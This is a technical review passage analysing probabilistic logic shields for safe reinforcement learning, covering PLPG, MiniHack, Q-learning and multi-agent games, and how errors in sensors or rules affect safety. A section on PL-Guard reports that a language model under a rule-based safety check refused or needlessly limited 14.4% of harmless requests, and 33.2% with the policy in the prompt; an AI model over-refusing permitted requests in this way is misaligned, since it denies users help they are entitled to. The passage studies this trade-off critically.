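These runs are also a good test of the policy mismatch. With perfect sensors and the rules printed in the paper, every action safety is 0 or 1, so VSRL and PLPG turn a given base policy into the same shielded policy whenever a safe action exists. The agent trained with only the shielded policy gradient then differs from VSRL only in its update. It earned a higher return in all six games, averaging 0.73 against 0.60, and had fewer violations in five games and the same number in the sixth. The correct update therefore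 seems to matter in practice, though a blocking shield could use it too.

In Car Racing with perfect sensors, adding the safety loss reduced violations from 0.58 to 0.21 on the smoother track and from 0.32 to 0.17 on the other. This is hard to explain, because under these rules the shielded policy's safety is always 1, so the safety loss is zero and should have no effect. Chance may have contributed, since each average covers only five runs and Yang and colleagues chose the value of α with the fewest violations, but the gap seems large for that. Another possibility is that the code applied the loss to the base policy, whose safety can be below 1, or used different rules from the printed ones.

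### Choosing the weight of the safety loss

For the runs with noisy sensors, the paper reports the return and the violations at all five values of α:

| Return | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, no slipping | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Stars, slipping | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
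| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Car Racing, smoother | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Car Racing, curvier | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

| Violations | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, no slipping | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Stars, slipping | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
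| Pacman, one ghost | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Car Racing, smoother | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Car Racing, curvier | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Raising the safety loss's weight α from 0 to 0.1 reduces average violations by 29% and barely lowers the return. Larger weights lower the return without making the agents safer on average. In Pacman, the safety loss didn't help at any weight.

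Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each game to minimise violations, then reported those same runs as PLPG's results. This favours PLPG over PPO and VSRL, which had no comparable setting to tune, though ε-VSRL had several values of ε to choose from. But with α fixed at 0.1 in every game, PLPG's averages of 0.74 for return and 0.35 for violations would still beat all three competitors.

At α = 5, average return falls to 0.30 and violations rise to 0.60, more than with VSRL. In the easier version of Stars, the number of crashes increases from about 150 to 7,500. The large safety term likely made training unstable, since PPO's safeguard against large policy changes applies to the reward term and not to a separate loss. Excessive caution can't explain the crashes, because an agent that stood still would never crash.

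## Use in MiniHack, in games with several agents and with Q-learning

The 2023 experiments covered three games, each with a single agent trained with the learning algorithm PPO. Researchers at KU Leuven have since built software that lets other people write shields for a dungeon game. Satchit Chatterji and Erman Acar at the University of Amsterdam have applied shields to groups of agents and to Q-learning, a different kind of learning algorithm.

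### Writing a shield for MiniHack

In most MiniHack levels, the agent has to cross a small grid to reach a staircase. To shield such an agent with the codebase from *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, a user writes a ProbLog file with the safety rules and a function that turns the game's observation into sensor readings. A few lines of Python then attach the shield to a PPO agent and start training. Visitors to the project's website can load trained agents, add lava to a level, or give an agent a different shield. The software won the award for best technical demonstration at AAAI 2025, a large AI conference, according to the project page, *NeSy MiniHack*.

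Its developers assume perfect sensors throughout, because MiniHack can supply the contents of each cell as symbols instead of pixels. They built four environments. Venturato (2025), in *Relational Neurosymbolic Sequential Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis, prints the safety program for each:

| Environment | Task | Sensors | What the rules penalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | Walk past a strip of lava to the staircase | 8 | Moving into lava or a wall |
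| Key Room | Fetch a key and open a door | 14 | Moving into a wall; any move that doesn't fetch the key or, later, open the door |
| Monster Room | Reach the staircase while a monster gives chase | 17 | Moving within the monster's reach |
| Lava Lake | Cross a slippery floor with patches of lava | 4 | Moving or slipping into lava |

The Monster Room program has to account for a moving hazard. The monster moves only every other step, so one sensor reports whether it can move now. If it can, the rules also forbid the agent from moving towards a monster two cells away, since the agent and monster could enter the same cell at once.

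### Comparison with reward shaping

Venturato compared the shielded agents with PPO agents that had no shield and had to learn about danger from penalties in the reward, a technique called reward shaping. Falling into the lava costs 1 in Cliff and 0.5 in Lava Lake, and dying in Monster Room costs 0.5. Every step costs 0.01, and completing the task earns 0.5 or 1. The agents needed this many training steps to reach the best policy:

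| Environment | Penalties only | With shield | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 times |
| Monster Room | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| Key Room | 600,000 | 200,000 | 3 times |
| Lava Lake | over 3,000,000 | 100,000 | over 30 times |

The shielded agents never died during training in Cliff or Monster Room. In Lava Lake, they died 10 to 100 times less often than the unshielded ones. These results come from three runs per environment.

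Part of the speed-up comes from rules that help the agent with its task rather than keep it safe. Nothing can kill the agent in Key Room, so "unsafe" there means "not making progress". When one of the four moves fetches the key, that move has an action safety of 1 and each of the others has at most 0.1. With the shield, an untrained agent that favours no direction then fetches the key at least 77% of the time instead of 25%. In Cliff, the shield also forbids walking into walls, which is harmless but wastes a step. The unshielded agents had no such help.

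In Lava Lake, the program contains the true probabilities of moving in the intended direction (0.9) and of slipping to each side (0.05). The printed program for Stars lacked this correction. Including the true probabilities makes the estimates exact for the next step, but it requires the designer to know how the environment works.

Even with exact estimates, reweighting leaves some avoidable risk. Suppose the only lava is in the cell above the agent. Moving up has a safety of 0.1, moving left or right 0.95, and moving down 1. For a base policy that chooses all four equally often, the shield reduces the risk of landing in lava from 25% to 6%. About half of the remaining risk comes from slips and half from choosing to move up.

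Training has to remove the rest, which may be why Venturato gave the safety loss a weight α of 30 in Lava Lake and only 0.1 elsewhere. In Cliff and Monster Room, α has no effect, because both sensors and rules are certain and the safety loss is therefore zero whenever a safe action exists. This explains the difference better than the thesis's recommendation to choose α in proportion to the size of the rewards, since the rewards in Lava Lake are about as large as in the other environments.

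For the same reason, a blocking shield with the same rules would have produced the same shielded policies in these two environments. The results show that a shield helps, but not that a probabilistic shield is better than a blocking one. Venturato could have tested this in Key Room and Lava Lake, but did not include a blocking shield in the comparison.

### Changing the level or the shield after training

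*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* also claims that a user can add lava or monsters, or even change the shield, and a trained agent's safety is still guaranteed without retraining. In Venturato's example, two agents have learned to follow a path in Cliff, and new lava then appears on it. The unshielded agent walks into the lava and dies, while the shielded one goes around it.

The claim is correct for Cliff. The shield gives every move into lava a probability of zero, whatever the network has learned, and its rules, like those for Stars, work on any map. The claim is too strong for Lava Lake, where shielded agents died even during training.

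A shielded agent can also stay safe without completing its task. Suppose an agent has learned to move right with probability 0.97 and in each other direction with probability 0.01. If new lava appears on its right, the shield raises the probability of each of the other three moves to 1/3, and the agent moves at random until it finds a way past the lava. Venturato illustrates such a detour once, in Cliff, and does not report how often detours succeed.

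Venturato also describes unfinished work that replaces the perfect sensors. In MiniHack, an object detector finds lava and monsters in the game's images. In the driving simulator CARLA, a shielded agent learns to stay in its lane, using rough categories such as "too fast" or "too far left". The thesis has no measurements for either project.

### Adding the safety loss to Q-learning

PLPG trains a network that outputs action probabilities. Q-learning instead learns a value Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent uses these values to choose actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. Alternatively, a softmax function turns the values into action probabilities.

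After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Chatterji and Acar add PLPG's safety loss to the squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2 - \alpha \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)\Big]$$

This method is called probabilistic logic temporal difference learning (PLTD). The exploration rule supplies the base policy, and the shield reweights it as usual. A second version of PLTD replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of the action the agent takes next.

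The two terms can conflict. The squared error makes Q an accurate estimate of the return, but the safety loss changes Q for another reason. For a table of values, softmax exploration and data from the shielded policy, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\frac{x_a}{S} - 1\Big)$$

where x_a is the action safety and S the safety of the shielded policy. With the lava example's S of 0.8 and α = 1, the value of moving right ends up 0.44 too low, which discourages the risky move as intended. But the value of moving down ends up 0.125 too high. This error spreads to earlier states, because their targets use the highest value in the next state. Standing beside lava then looks slightly better than it is.

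With ε-greedy exploration, the safety loss may have no effect. A small change in the Q-values doesn't alter the action probabilities unless it changes which action has the highest value, so the loss usually has a gradient of zero.

Chatterji and Acar prove that PLTD converges to the best safe policy if the sensors are perfect, the problem is finite and the agent stores its values in a table. As in the argument for PLPG, the safety loss is then zero, so PLTD becomes ordinary Q-learning restricted to safe actions, which converges if the agent keeps trying every safe action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. This guarantee doesn't cover uncertain hazards either.

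The proof also takes the maximum over safe actions only, whereas Chatterji and Acar define the loss with the maximum over all actions. They call this a minor change of notation, but taking the maximum over all actions can make the targets wrong. The agent never tries a blocked action, so that action keeps its initial value. If every step has a negative reward and all values start at zero, the blocked action has a higher value than any permitted one.

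They also claim convergence for linear function approximation, in which the values are a weighted sum of state features. They rely on an earlier analysis of temporal-difference learning, but Q-learning with linear approximation can diverge. They leave the question open for neural networks.

Their own single-agent test gives PLTD little support. A cart had to balance a pole without entering the outer quarters of its track. Shielding PPO raised its safety score from about 0.88 to nearly 1 within ten episodes, but lowered its reward. Shielding Q-learning made no significant difference to safety, which was generally above 0.9 anyway. Chatterji and Acar suggest that the constraint may have been too easy to satisfy. They also point out that PLPG uses safety information in its policy gradient as well as in its safety loss, whereas PLTD has only the loss.

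### One shield per agent

In games with several agents, each agent has its own ProbLog program and sensor readings, and its shield reweights its actions as it would for a single agent. The environment then carries out all the agents' actions together. The computation for the shields grows linearly with the number of agents, because no program has to consider every combination of the agents' actions.

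The shields don't coordinate, so two cars may move into the same gap at the same moment. Each car's program rates the move as safe because the gap is still empty. A designer can add sensors for the other car's position, but sensors can't detect a move that car hasn't chosen yet.

Chatterji and Acar also use "safety" more broadly than Yang and colleagues do, to mean satisfying whatever rules the shield contains, even if breaking them would harm no one. This lets them use shields for equilibrium selection. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Many games have several, and agents that learn independently may settle on a poor one.

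### Stag-Hunt and Centipede

In Stag-Hunt, two agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each earns 5 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. The equilibrium probabilities that Chatterji and Acar give imply that an agent earns -1 for hunting the stag alone and 3 for hunting a hare while the other hunts the stag.

With these rewards, hunting the stag is better than hunting hares only if the other agent hunts the stag more than 60% of the time. Untrained agents hunt the stag about half the time, so the average reward is higher for hares (2.5) than for the stag (2), and the agents learn to move away from the better equilibrium.

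| Agents | Average reward | Share of stag hunting |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Shield that forbids hunting hares | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Shield for a 60/40 mixture | 2.57 | 0.58 |

The shield in the second row has a single rule, which makes hunting a hare unsafe. The shield in the third row is meant to keep the agents at a third equilibrium, in which each hunts the stag 60% of the time. For each action, its sensors measure the absolute difference between the action's share of the agent's last 50 actions and its intended share. The program treats this difference as the probability that the action is unsafe.

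This shield can't work as printed, because it always gives the two actions the same safety, so reweighting them changes nothing. For example, if an agent has hunted the stag 80% of the time, it is 20 points above the target for stags and 20 points below the target for hares, so both readings are 0.2. The experiment probably used a different formula, such as one that penalizes only the action the agent has taken too often.

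In Centipede, a game that tests patience, two agents take turns to continue or stop while a shared pot grows. An agent that stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half the pot minus 1. If neither stops in 50 rounds, they split the pot equally and earn 100.5 each. An agent always earns slightly more by stopping just before the other does, so perfectly rational players would stop on the first turn.

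PPO agents without a shield earned 42 on average, with wide variation between runs, while shielded agents earned 100.5 every time. Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration earned 35 without a shield and 100.5 with one. When both Q-learning agents choose at random, as they do early in training, they have a 25% chance of getting through each round, so they rarely reach the larger rewards.

The shield's only rule makes stopping unsafe. Since continuing is the only other action, the score of 100.5 follows from the rules of the game, and an untrained network with the same shield would achieve it too.

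### A weak and a strong shield

Markov Stag-Hunt is a harder test because the agents must also find each other. Two agents move on a 5 by 5 grid for 200 steps. An agent gets a reward of 2 for harvesting a plant. If the agents catch the stag together, each gets 10, but an agent that attacks it alone loses 2.

The weak shield's main rule is that when both agents are next to the stag, each must move towards it. The strong shield covers the whole hunt by requiring an agent to approach the stag, wait beside it until the other agent arrives, and then attack.

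| Agents | Plants harvested | Stags caught | Failed solo hunts | Return per agent | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 14 | not measured |
| Weak shield | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68 | 0.96 |
| Strong shield | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 387 | 0.95 |

The returns match these counts only if each joint catch is counted once for each agent. The strong shield therefore led to about 39 joint catches per episode, or one every five steps. With the weak shield, the agents harvested as many plants as before and caught the stag about six times. Their returns had a standard deviation of 35, so the return of any particular pair could be far from the average of 68.

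### Groups with only some agents shielded

In practice, the same designer rarely controls every agent. In *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, the first version of their study, Chatterji and Acar (2024) reported that when only one of two agents has a shield, the shielded agent strongly influences the other. This can happen in Stag-Hunt because, once the shielded agent always hunts the stag, the other earns 5 by joining in and only 3 by hunting hares. Until the unshielded agent learns this, the shielded agent may lose 1 in every round.

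The later version varies the number of shielded agents in groups of five. In Markov Stag-Hunt, the group caught more stags with each additional agent that had the strong shield. The effect was largest when all five agents shared the same networks. Even two shielded agents then led to far more cooperation than two did in groups with separate networks.

These totals don't show how much the unshielded agents changed, because shielded agents hunt more stags themselves. Because the agents share networks, the network that controls the unshielded agents has also learned from the shielded agents' experience. The result is therefore closer to one policy trained partly under a shield than to one agent influencing another.

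The same groups also played a public goods game. Each agent can put its money into a pot, which the game multiplies by a random factor and divides equally among all five. The shield's only rule was to contribute. When the factor averages between 1 and 5, contributing benefits the group but costs the contributor money, and more shields led to more cooperation and higher rewards. When it averages 0.5, contributions lose half their value, and more shields made the group poorer, although the shield still counted contributing as safe.

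With shared networks, cooperation was highest even when contributing lost money. PLPG's formulas don't explain this, because a shield that permits only one action fixes the shielded policy at that action. Neither the policy gradient nor the safety loss then depends on the network's parameters, so the shielded agents' policy updates should be zero. The code may have applied the safety loss to the base policy, which would also explain a puzzling result in the 2023 Car Racing experiments.

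### When the rules contain the answer

Many of these shields leave the agents little to learn. In Stag-Hunt and Centipede, the shield forbids every action except the one the designer wants. The strong shield in Markov Stag-Hunt is close to a complete strategy for catching stags. Chatterji and Acar prove that, for any game, a designer can write a shield that forces a single chosen action. A comparison with an agent that chooses at random among the actions the strong shield permits would have shown how much learning added to the return.

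The safety scores are also circular, since the shield that steers the agents is usually also used to score them. In Centipede, a shielded agent has a safety score of 1.00 because the program defines continuing as safe. In Markov Stag-Hunt, the weak and strong shields have nearly equal scores, although agents with the strong shield caught six times as many stags. These two scores are not comparable, because each measures how well agents follow a different set of rules.

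The returns and the numbers of stags don't have this problem, because they come from the game. They show that a few lines of ProbLog can lead agents to a better outcome that they rarely find by themselves. This is useful when the agents can't coordinate on the best outcome, but the designer must know which outcome that is to write the rules. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that such rules are harder to write for complex, changing environments and may contain the designer's biases.

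The weak shield is the best evidence that learning adds something. Its rule applies only when both agents are already beside the stag, so they had to learn on their own that approaching it was worthwhile. The average return still rose from 14 to 68.

### Rules for a language model's replies

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProbLog without reinforcement learning, to check a language model's replies. For each request and draft reply, a model estimates the probability of statements such as "the request concerns weapons" and "the reply gives instructions". ProbLog combines these probabilities to estimate whether the reply helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless. If the first estimate exceeds 0.5, the system tells the model to refuse. If only the second does, it tells the model to answer helpfully. Because of this threshold, PL-Guard works more like a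 blocking shield than like one that reweights actions. The test used Phi-3, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, and another language model judged the final replies. PL-Guard reduced unsafe compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with, from 22.0% to 0.5%, but raised over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it refused or needlessly limited, from 2.0% to 14.4%. Asking the same model to judge and revise its own drafts gave 6.0% unsafe compliance and 5.2% over-refusal, while putting the safety policy in the prompt gave 0.0% and 33.2%. With PL-Guard, users can also inspect the probabilities behind each decision. Using more detailed rules, with 16 statements instead of 4, reduced unsafe compliance from 2.0% to 0.5%, but using 24 brought no further gain. The rules can't correct a bad estimate. The model gave one request for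 another person's official record only a 6% probability of being harmful, so ProbLog let the reply through. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate these probabilities, so a figure of 6% need not mean that 6% of such requests are harmful.

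## What happens when the sensors or the rules are wrong

The proof that shielding never lowers a policy's estimated safety compares two estimates from the same safety program, so it holds no matter how wrong those estimates are. The agent's risk of harm depends on the policy's true safety, and similar algebra shows when shielding improves that too.

### The effect on true safety

Write x for the program's estimate of an action's safety, t for the action's true safety and μ for the average of x under the base policy. The shield multiplies each action's probability by x/μ, so the true safety of the shielded policy is the average of xt divided by μ. Subtracting the base policy's true safety gives the change:

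$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,t]}{\mu} - \mathbb{E}[t] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,t] - \mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}[t]}{\mu} \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,t)}{\mu}$$

The shield helps if the covariance is positive, which means the actions with high estimates also tend to be the ones that are truly safe. It does harm if the covariance is negative and makes no difference if it is zero. When the estimates are exact, x equals t and the covariance becomes the variance from the earlier formula.

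In the lava example, the sensors report lava on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Suppose they are wrong and the only lava is on the left:

| | Left | Right | Down | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated safety | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | |
| True safety | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Base policy | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | True safety 0.90 |
| Shielded policy | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.56 | True safety 0.75 |

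The average of xt is 0.27, so the covariance is 0.27 - 0.36 × 0.90 = -0.054. Dividing by 0.36 gives a change of -0.15. The agent already tended to move right, which was a good choice, and the shield made it do so less often.

Despite such a case, the shield still improves safety on average if the readings are well calibrated. The lava is then on the right in 90% of the situations that produce these readings. Averaged over those situations, true safety equals estimated safety, and the shield raises it from 0.36 to 0.80.

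Given the same readings, a blocking shield with a threshold of 0.5 forbids moving right. Its true safety is 1.00 if the only lava is on the right and 0.67 if it is on the left. Reweighting gives 0.81 and 0.75, so its safety depends less on where the lava is.

The covariance also breaks down into a sum over pairs of actions:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,t) = \sum_{a<b} \pi(a)\,\pi(b)\,(x_a - x_b)(t_a - t_b)$$

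Each pair of actions that the program ranks correctly by safety adds to the sum, and each pair it ranks wrongly subtracts from it. A program that ranks every pair correctly therefore can't make the policy less safe at that step, even if all its numbers are wrong. A wrongly ranked pair matters most when the base policy often takes both actions.

### Errors in the sensors

A sensor can also be badly calibrated, even if it is accurate. When a calibrated sensor reads 0.9, the hazard is present 90% of the time. A fire sensor might instead read 0.51 for every cell with a fire and 0.49 for every cell without one. Rounding these readings to 0 or 1 always gives the correct answer, so a blocking shield works perfectly, but a reweighting shield barely helps. If the agent is equally likely to move into a burning cell or an empty one, reweighting lowers its chance of getting burnt only from 50% to 49%.

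Bad calibration does more damage when sensors err in opposite directions. Suppose the right-hand sensor reads 0.6 when the real chance of a fire is 0.3, and the left-hand sensor reads 0.1 when the real chance is 0.5. The program then rates moving left as safer, when moving right is actually safer. If the agent would choose each move with equal probability without the shield, the shield lowers the true probability of a safe move from 0.60 to 0.56.

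Sensors can also fail together, although ProbLog treats their readings as independent. Suppose a car crashes when it accelerates only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss an obstacle, and each has a 10% chance of missing one. The program computes a risk of 1%, but if fog blinds both sensors at once, the real risk may be close to 10%. If braking has a safety of 0.95, the program ranks accelerating as safer, at 0.99, even though the true safety of accelerating is only about 0.90. The programmer could fix this by adding a fact for fog, but only if they anticipate the problem.

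In the 2023 games, one network produces all the sensor readings from one image, so a bad image can make all of them wrong. If the network then detects no fire anywhere, every action gets a safety of about 1 and the shield has almost no effect. If all four fire sensors in Stars instead read 0.9, an agent that would otherwise choose every action equally often stays where it is 71% of the time.

Errors can also repeat over time. The shield has no memory, and the image of a motionless fire changes little from one step to the next. A network that misses the fire once will probably miss it again, so the chance of getting past it safely can't be calculated as if the readings were independent.

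### Errors in the rules

A hazard that no rule mentions has a probability of zero in ProbLog. The car example has no rule about being hit from behind, so braking has an action safety of 1. Suppose a lorry is following so closely that it hits the car 60% of the time when the car brakes. The shield raises the probability of braking from 0.10 to 0.17, so the chance of a collision from behind rises from 6% to 10%. The shield still helps overall, because it makes the car accelerate less. True safety rises from 0.53 to 0.66, though the program's estimate is 0.76.

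Something similar may have happened in Markov Stag-Hunt, the grid game where Chatterji and Acar shielded two agents. Their weak shield has no rule against attacking the stag alone. Failed solo hunts were more than twice as common with it as without a shield, yet the shield's own safety score was close to perfect.

A wrong probability in a rule often matters less than a missing rule. The car's program assumes a 40% chance of a crash when the car turns right into an obstacle. If the real figure is 90%, turning right has a true safety of 0.55 instead of 0.80, but it still ranks between accelerating and turning left. Even with the wrong probability, the shield raises true safety from 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.71 if the probability were correct.

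Training can correct such errors or entrench them. In the lava example, PLPG's safety loss encourages moving left, because the program assigns that move an above-average probability of being safe. If the lava is really on the left, the policy learns to move toward it. A reward that penalizes falling into lava counteracts this, and how quickly the agent recovers depends on α, the weight of the safety loss. If the reward doesn't penalize the violation, nothing in training counteracts the program's error.

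### What the 2023 results show about sensors

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* compares perfect sensors with "noisy" ones, but the noisy sensors were more than 99% accurate on 100 test images. If accuracy means the share of images with every reading correct, the noisy sensors made no mistakes, and their true error rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

A high overall accuracy can also hide missed hazards. The training images for Stars had fires in 30 of 225 cells, or 13%. If 1% of readings are wrong and all the errors are missed fires, the sensor misses about 7.5% of fires. An agent that spends much of its time beside fires would then get wrong readings more than 1% of the time.

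For both VSRL and PLPG, average violations were nearly the same with perfect sensors as with imperfect ones. VSRL rounds sensor readings to 0 or 1, which changes nothing when the readings are perfect, yet it was no safer with perfect sensors. Its gap to PLPG was also about the same with either kind. These results don't support Yang and colleagues' claim that rounding harms safety even when the imperfect sensors are this accurate. They indicate that PLPG's safety advantage did not come mainly from its handling of uncertain readings.

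The results provide more evidence about wrong rules. With perfect sensors, both shields prevented virtually all violations in the easier version of Stars. Many remained in the harder version, where the agent can slip but the printed program has no rule for slipping. The program always counts standing still as safe, so its estimate of the shielded policy's safety should have been 1 at every step. If the printed program is the one used in the experiments, every one of these violations came from a danger it did not account for.

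The comparison is imperfect because the maps probably differ as well. The highest return on the scale is 45 in the easier version and 13 in the harder one. A rule for slipping might not have helped much by itself. Moving past a single fire would have had a safety of 0.95 instead of 1, and so small a difference hardly affects the reweighting. The correct estimate would have mattered more for the safety loss, which can build up a small preference over many updates.

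### Why the blocking shield failed in Car Racing

In Car Racing, VSRL with perfect sensors drove onto the grass more often than PPO did without a shield, while PLPG drove onto it far less often. VSRL failed partly because the rules ignore inertia. They respond to grass beside the car, but a fast car may be unable to avoid the grass by the time a sensor detects it. The program then rates braking, doing nothing and turning away as equally safe.

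The rules also forbid accelerating whenever there is grass on only one side, even if the car is driving parallel to the edge. This can make matters worse. The agent can only turn the wheel as far as it will go, which might make a fast car skid. Suppose a car has grass on its left and these true safeties:

| | Accelerate | Do nothing | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
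| Program's estimate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True safety | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Shielded policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

The shield lowers true safety from 0.74 to 0.65. It rightly forbids turning left, but it also replaces the agent's fairly safe habit, accelerating, with sharp right turns.

None of this explains why PLPG did so much better with the same rules. Yang and colleagues argue that when the sensors don't capture the danger, an agent has to act slightly unsafely to learn, and that VSRL can't do this, unlike PPO, PLPG and ε-VSRL. But with perfect sensors and the printed rules, PLPG's shield forbids the same actions as VSRL's.

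Their tests of ε-VSRL, which accepts any proposed action with probability ε, don't fit the argument well either. These runs used noisy sensors:

| Value of ε | Violations, smoother track | Violations, curvier track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 1 (PPO) | 0.60 | 0.55 |

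On the curvier track, every ε value from 0.005 to 0.2 led to more violations than ε = 0, which suggests that a little risk-taking doesn't reduce them. The figures also vary so much that an average over five runs looks unreliable in this game.

The safety loss is a better explanation. With perfect sensors, agents trained with only the loss had about as few violations as those trained with full PLPG, while agents trained with only the shielded policy gradient had far more. So in this game the benefit came from training the network, and the shield itself added little.

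A plausible explanation is that the network uses the same parameters in every state, so a loss that discourages accelerating and turning towards the grass at the edge may also make the agent drive more cautiously before it gets there. A blocking shield acts only at the edge, when it may be too late. The agent doesn't learn this caution directly from the reward, because it loses no points for driving on grass and loses 100 only if it leaves the map. This explanation holds only if the code applied the loss to the base policy instead of the shielded one.

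### How much error a shield can tolerate

A direct test would gradually raise the sensors' error rate in one game from 1% to perhaps 30%, and then do the same for the rules. Yang and colleagues did not run such a test, and there is none in the later work on these shields by Venturato, by Chatterji and Acar, or by Ascari and colleagues. Chatterji and Acar compared a weak set of rules with a strong one, but this varied how much the rules cover, not how often they are wrong.

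A small calculation gives some idea of what to expect. An agent has two moves, which its base policy chooses equally often, and exactly one of them leads into a fire. The sensors point to the wrong move with probability e. They are calibrated, so they report a fire with probability 1 - e in the cell they point to and e in the other. Reweighting then gives a true safety of (1 - e)² + e², and blocking gives 1 - e:

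| Sensor error e | No shield | Reweighting | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both shields help as long as the sensors are right more than half the time, but blocking is safer than reweighting at every error rate between 0 and 50%. Blocking always picks the move that is more likely to be safe. Reweighting picks that move only as often as it is likely to be safe, which psychologists call probability matching. The example favors blocking because one reading is always above the threshold and the other below it. When several risky actions all fall below the threshold, as in the earlier Stars example, reweighting can be safer. The calculation also covers only one step and leaves out learning, but it suggests that using uncertain readings directly doesn't automatically make a shield more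 robust to them.

### Shields that allow for misreadings

Some blocking shields use the network's measured error rate instead of assuming its output is correct. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. The paper applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a network's single best guess with a set of guesses. The designer chooses how often the set must contain the true state, say 95% of the time, and the method uses labelled test images to make the sets large enough. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. For example, if the set includes positions slightly left and far left of the centre line, the steering command must be safe in both.

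In Scarbro and colleagues' case study, the aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state with this approach than with a shield that trusted the best guess. However, some sets leave no permitted action, and they suggest handing control to a person in that case.

The 95% figure holds only if the test images resemble those the aircraft's camera takes in use. A new policy that drives closer to the edge will produce more images from there, where the network may be less accurate. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the error rates separately for each true state, so a change in how often the agent visits a state doesn't affect them. It also replaces each error rate with a range, because a finite set of labelled images can't determine the rate exactly.

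One shield uses past observations to track every set of probabilities for the true state that fits the history and the ranges given for the sensors' error rates. It permits an action only if the action is likely enough to be acceptable under all of them. This improved safety over existing shields in four test problems. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, so there is also a faster version without one. If the error rates change, for example because of bad weather, the shield covers the change only if the new rates stay within the ranges.

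Both methods need a model of how the agent's actions change the state, a requirement that probabilistic logic shields were meant to avoid. But a designer could use the first step, correcting the sensor's readings, without such a model. The labelled images used to test a sensor's accuracy can also show how often there is a hazard when the sensor reads 0.9, and the designer can adjust the reading to match that frequency.

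### Learning the rules from an expert

If the person writing the rules might forget or misstate one, the rules can be learned from examples instead. Three of the inventors of probabilistic logic shields tried this before they published the shield. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (Rens, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that takes states an expert has labelled as safe or dangerous and looks for a formula that is true of all the safe states and none of the dangerous ones. The formulas have the form "with probability at least 0.9, this situation will occur within three steps" or "will last for three steps".

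The search starts with very general formulas and makes them more specific, for example by adding a condition or by requiring two conditions to refer to the same object. If a formula fails to cover a safe state, every more specific version will too, so the algorithm skips them all.

An algorithm that learns safety formulas from examples was tested in a simulated warehouse with six objects, a mix of water containers, rubidium containers and separators. Rubidium explodes on contact with water. In the first test, a state was safe if a stack with rubidium on top of a separator on top of water could be reached within three steps with probability at least 0.9. The algorithm found this formula every time after checking a few hundred candidates, even with only four safe examples and no dangerous ones.

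The target formula in the second test was that two rubidium containers were touching or two water containers were touching, but the algorithm's language has no "or". With four safe examples, the algorithm sometimes learned little more than that one object was on top of another. With eight safe examples and at least four dangerous ones, it found no formula. Finding no formula is at least a visible failure, whereas someone might mistake the vague formula for a real rule.

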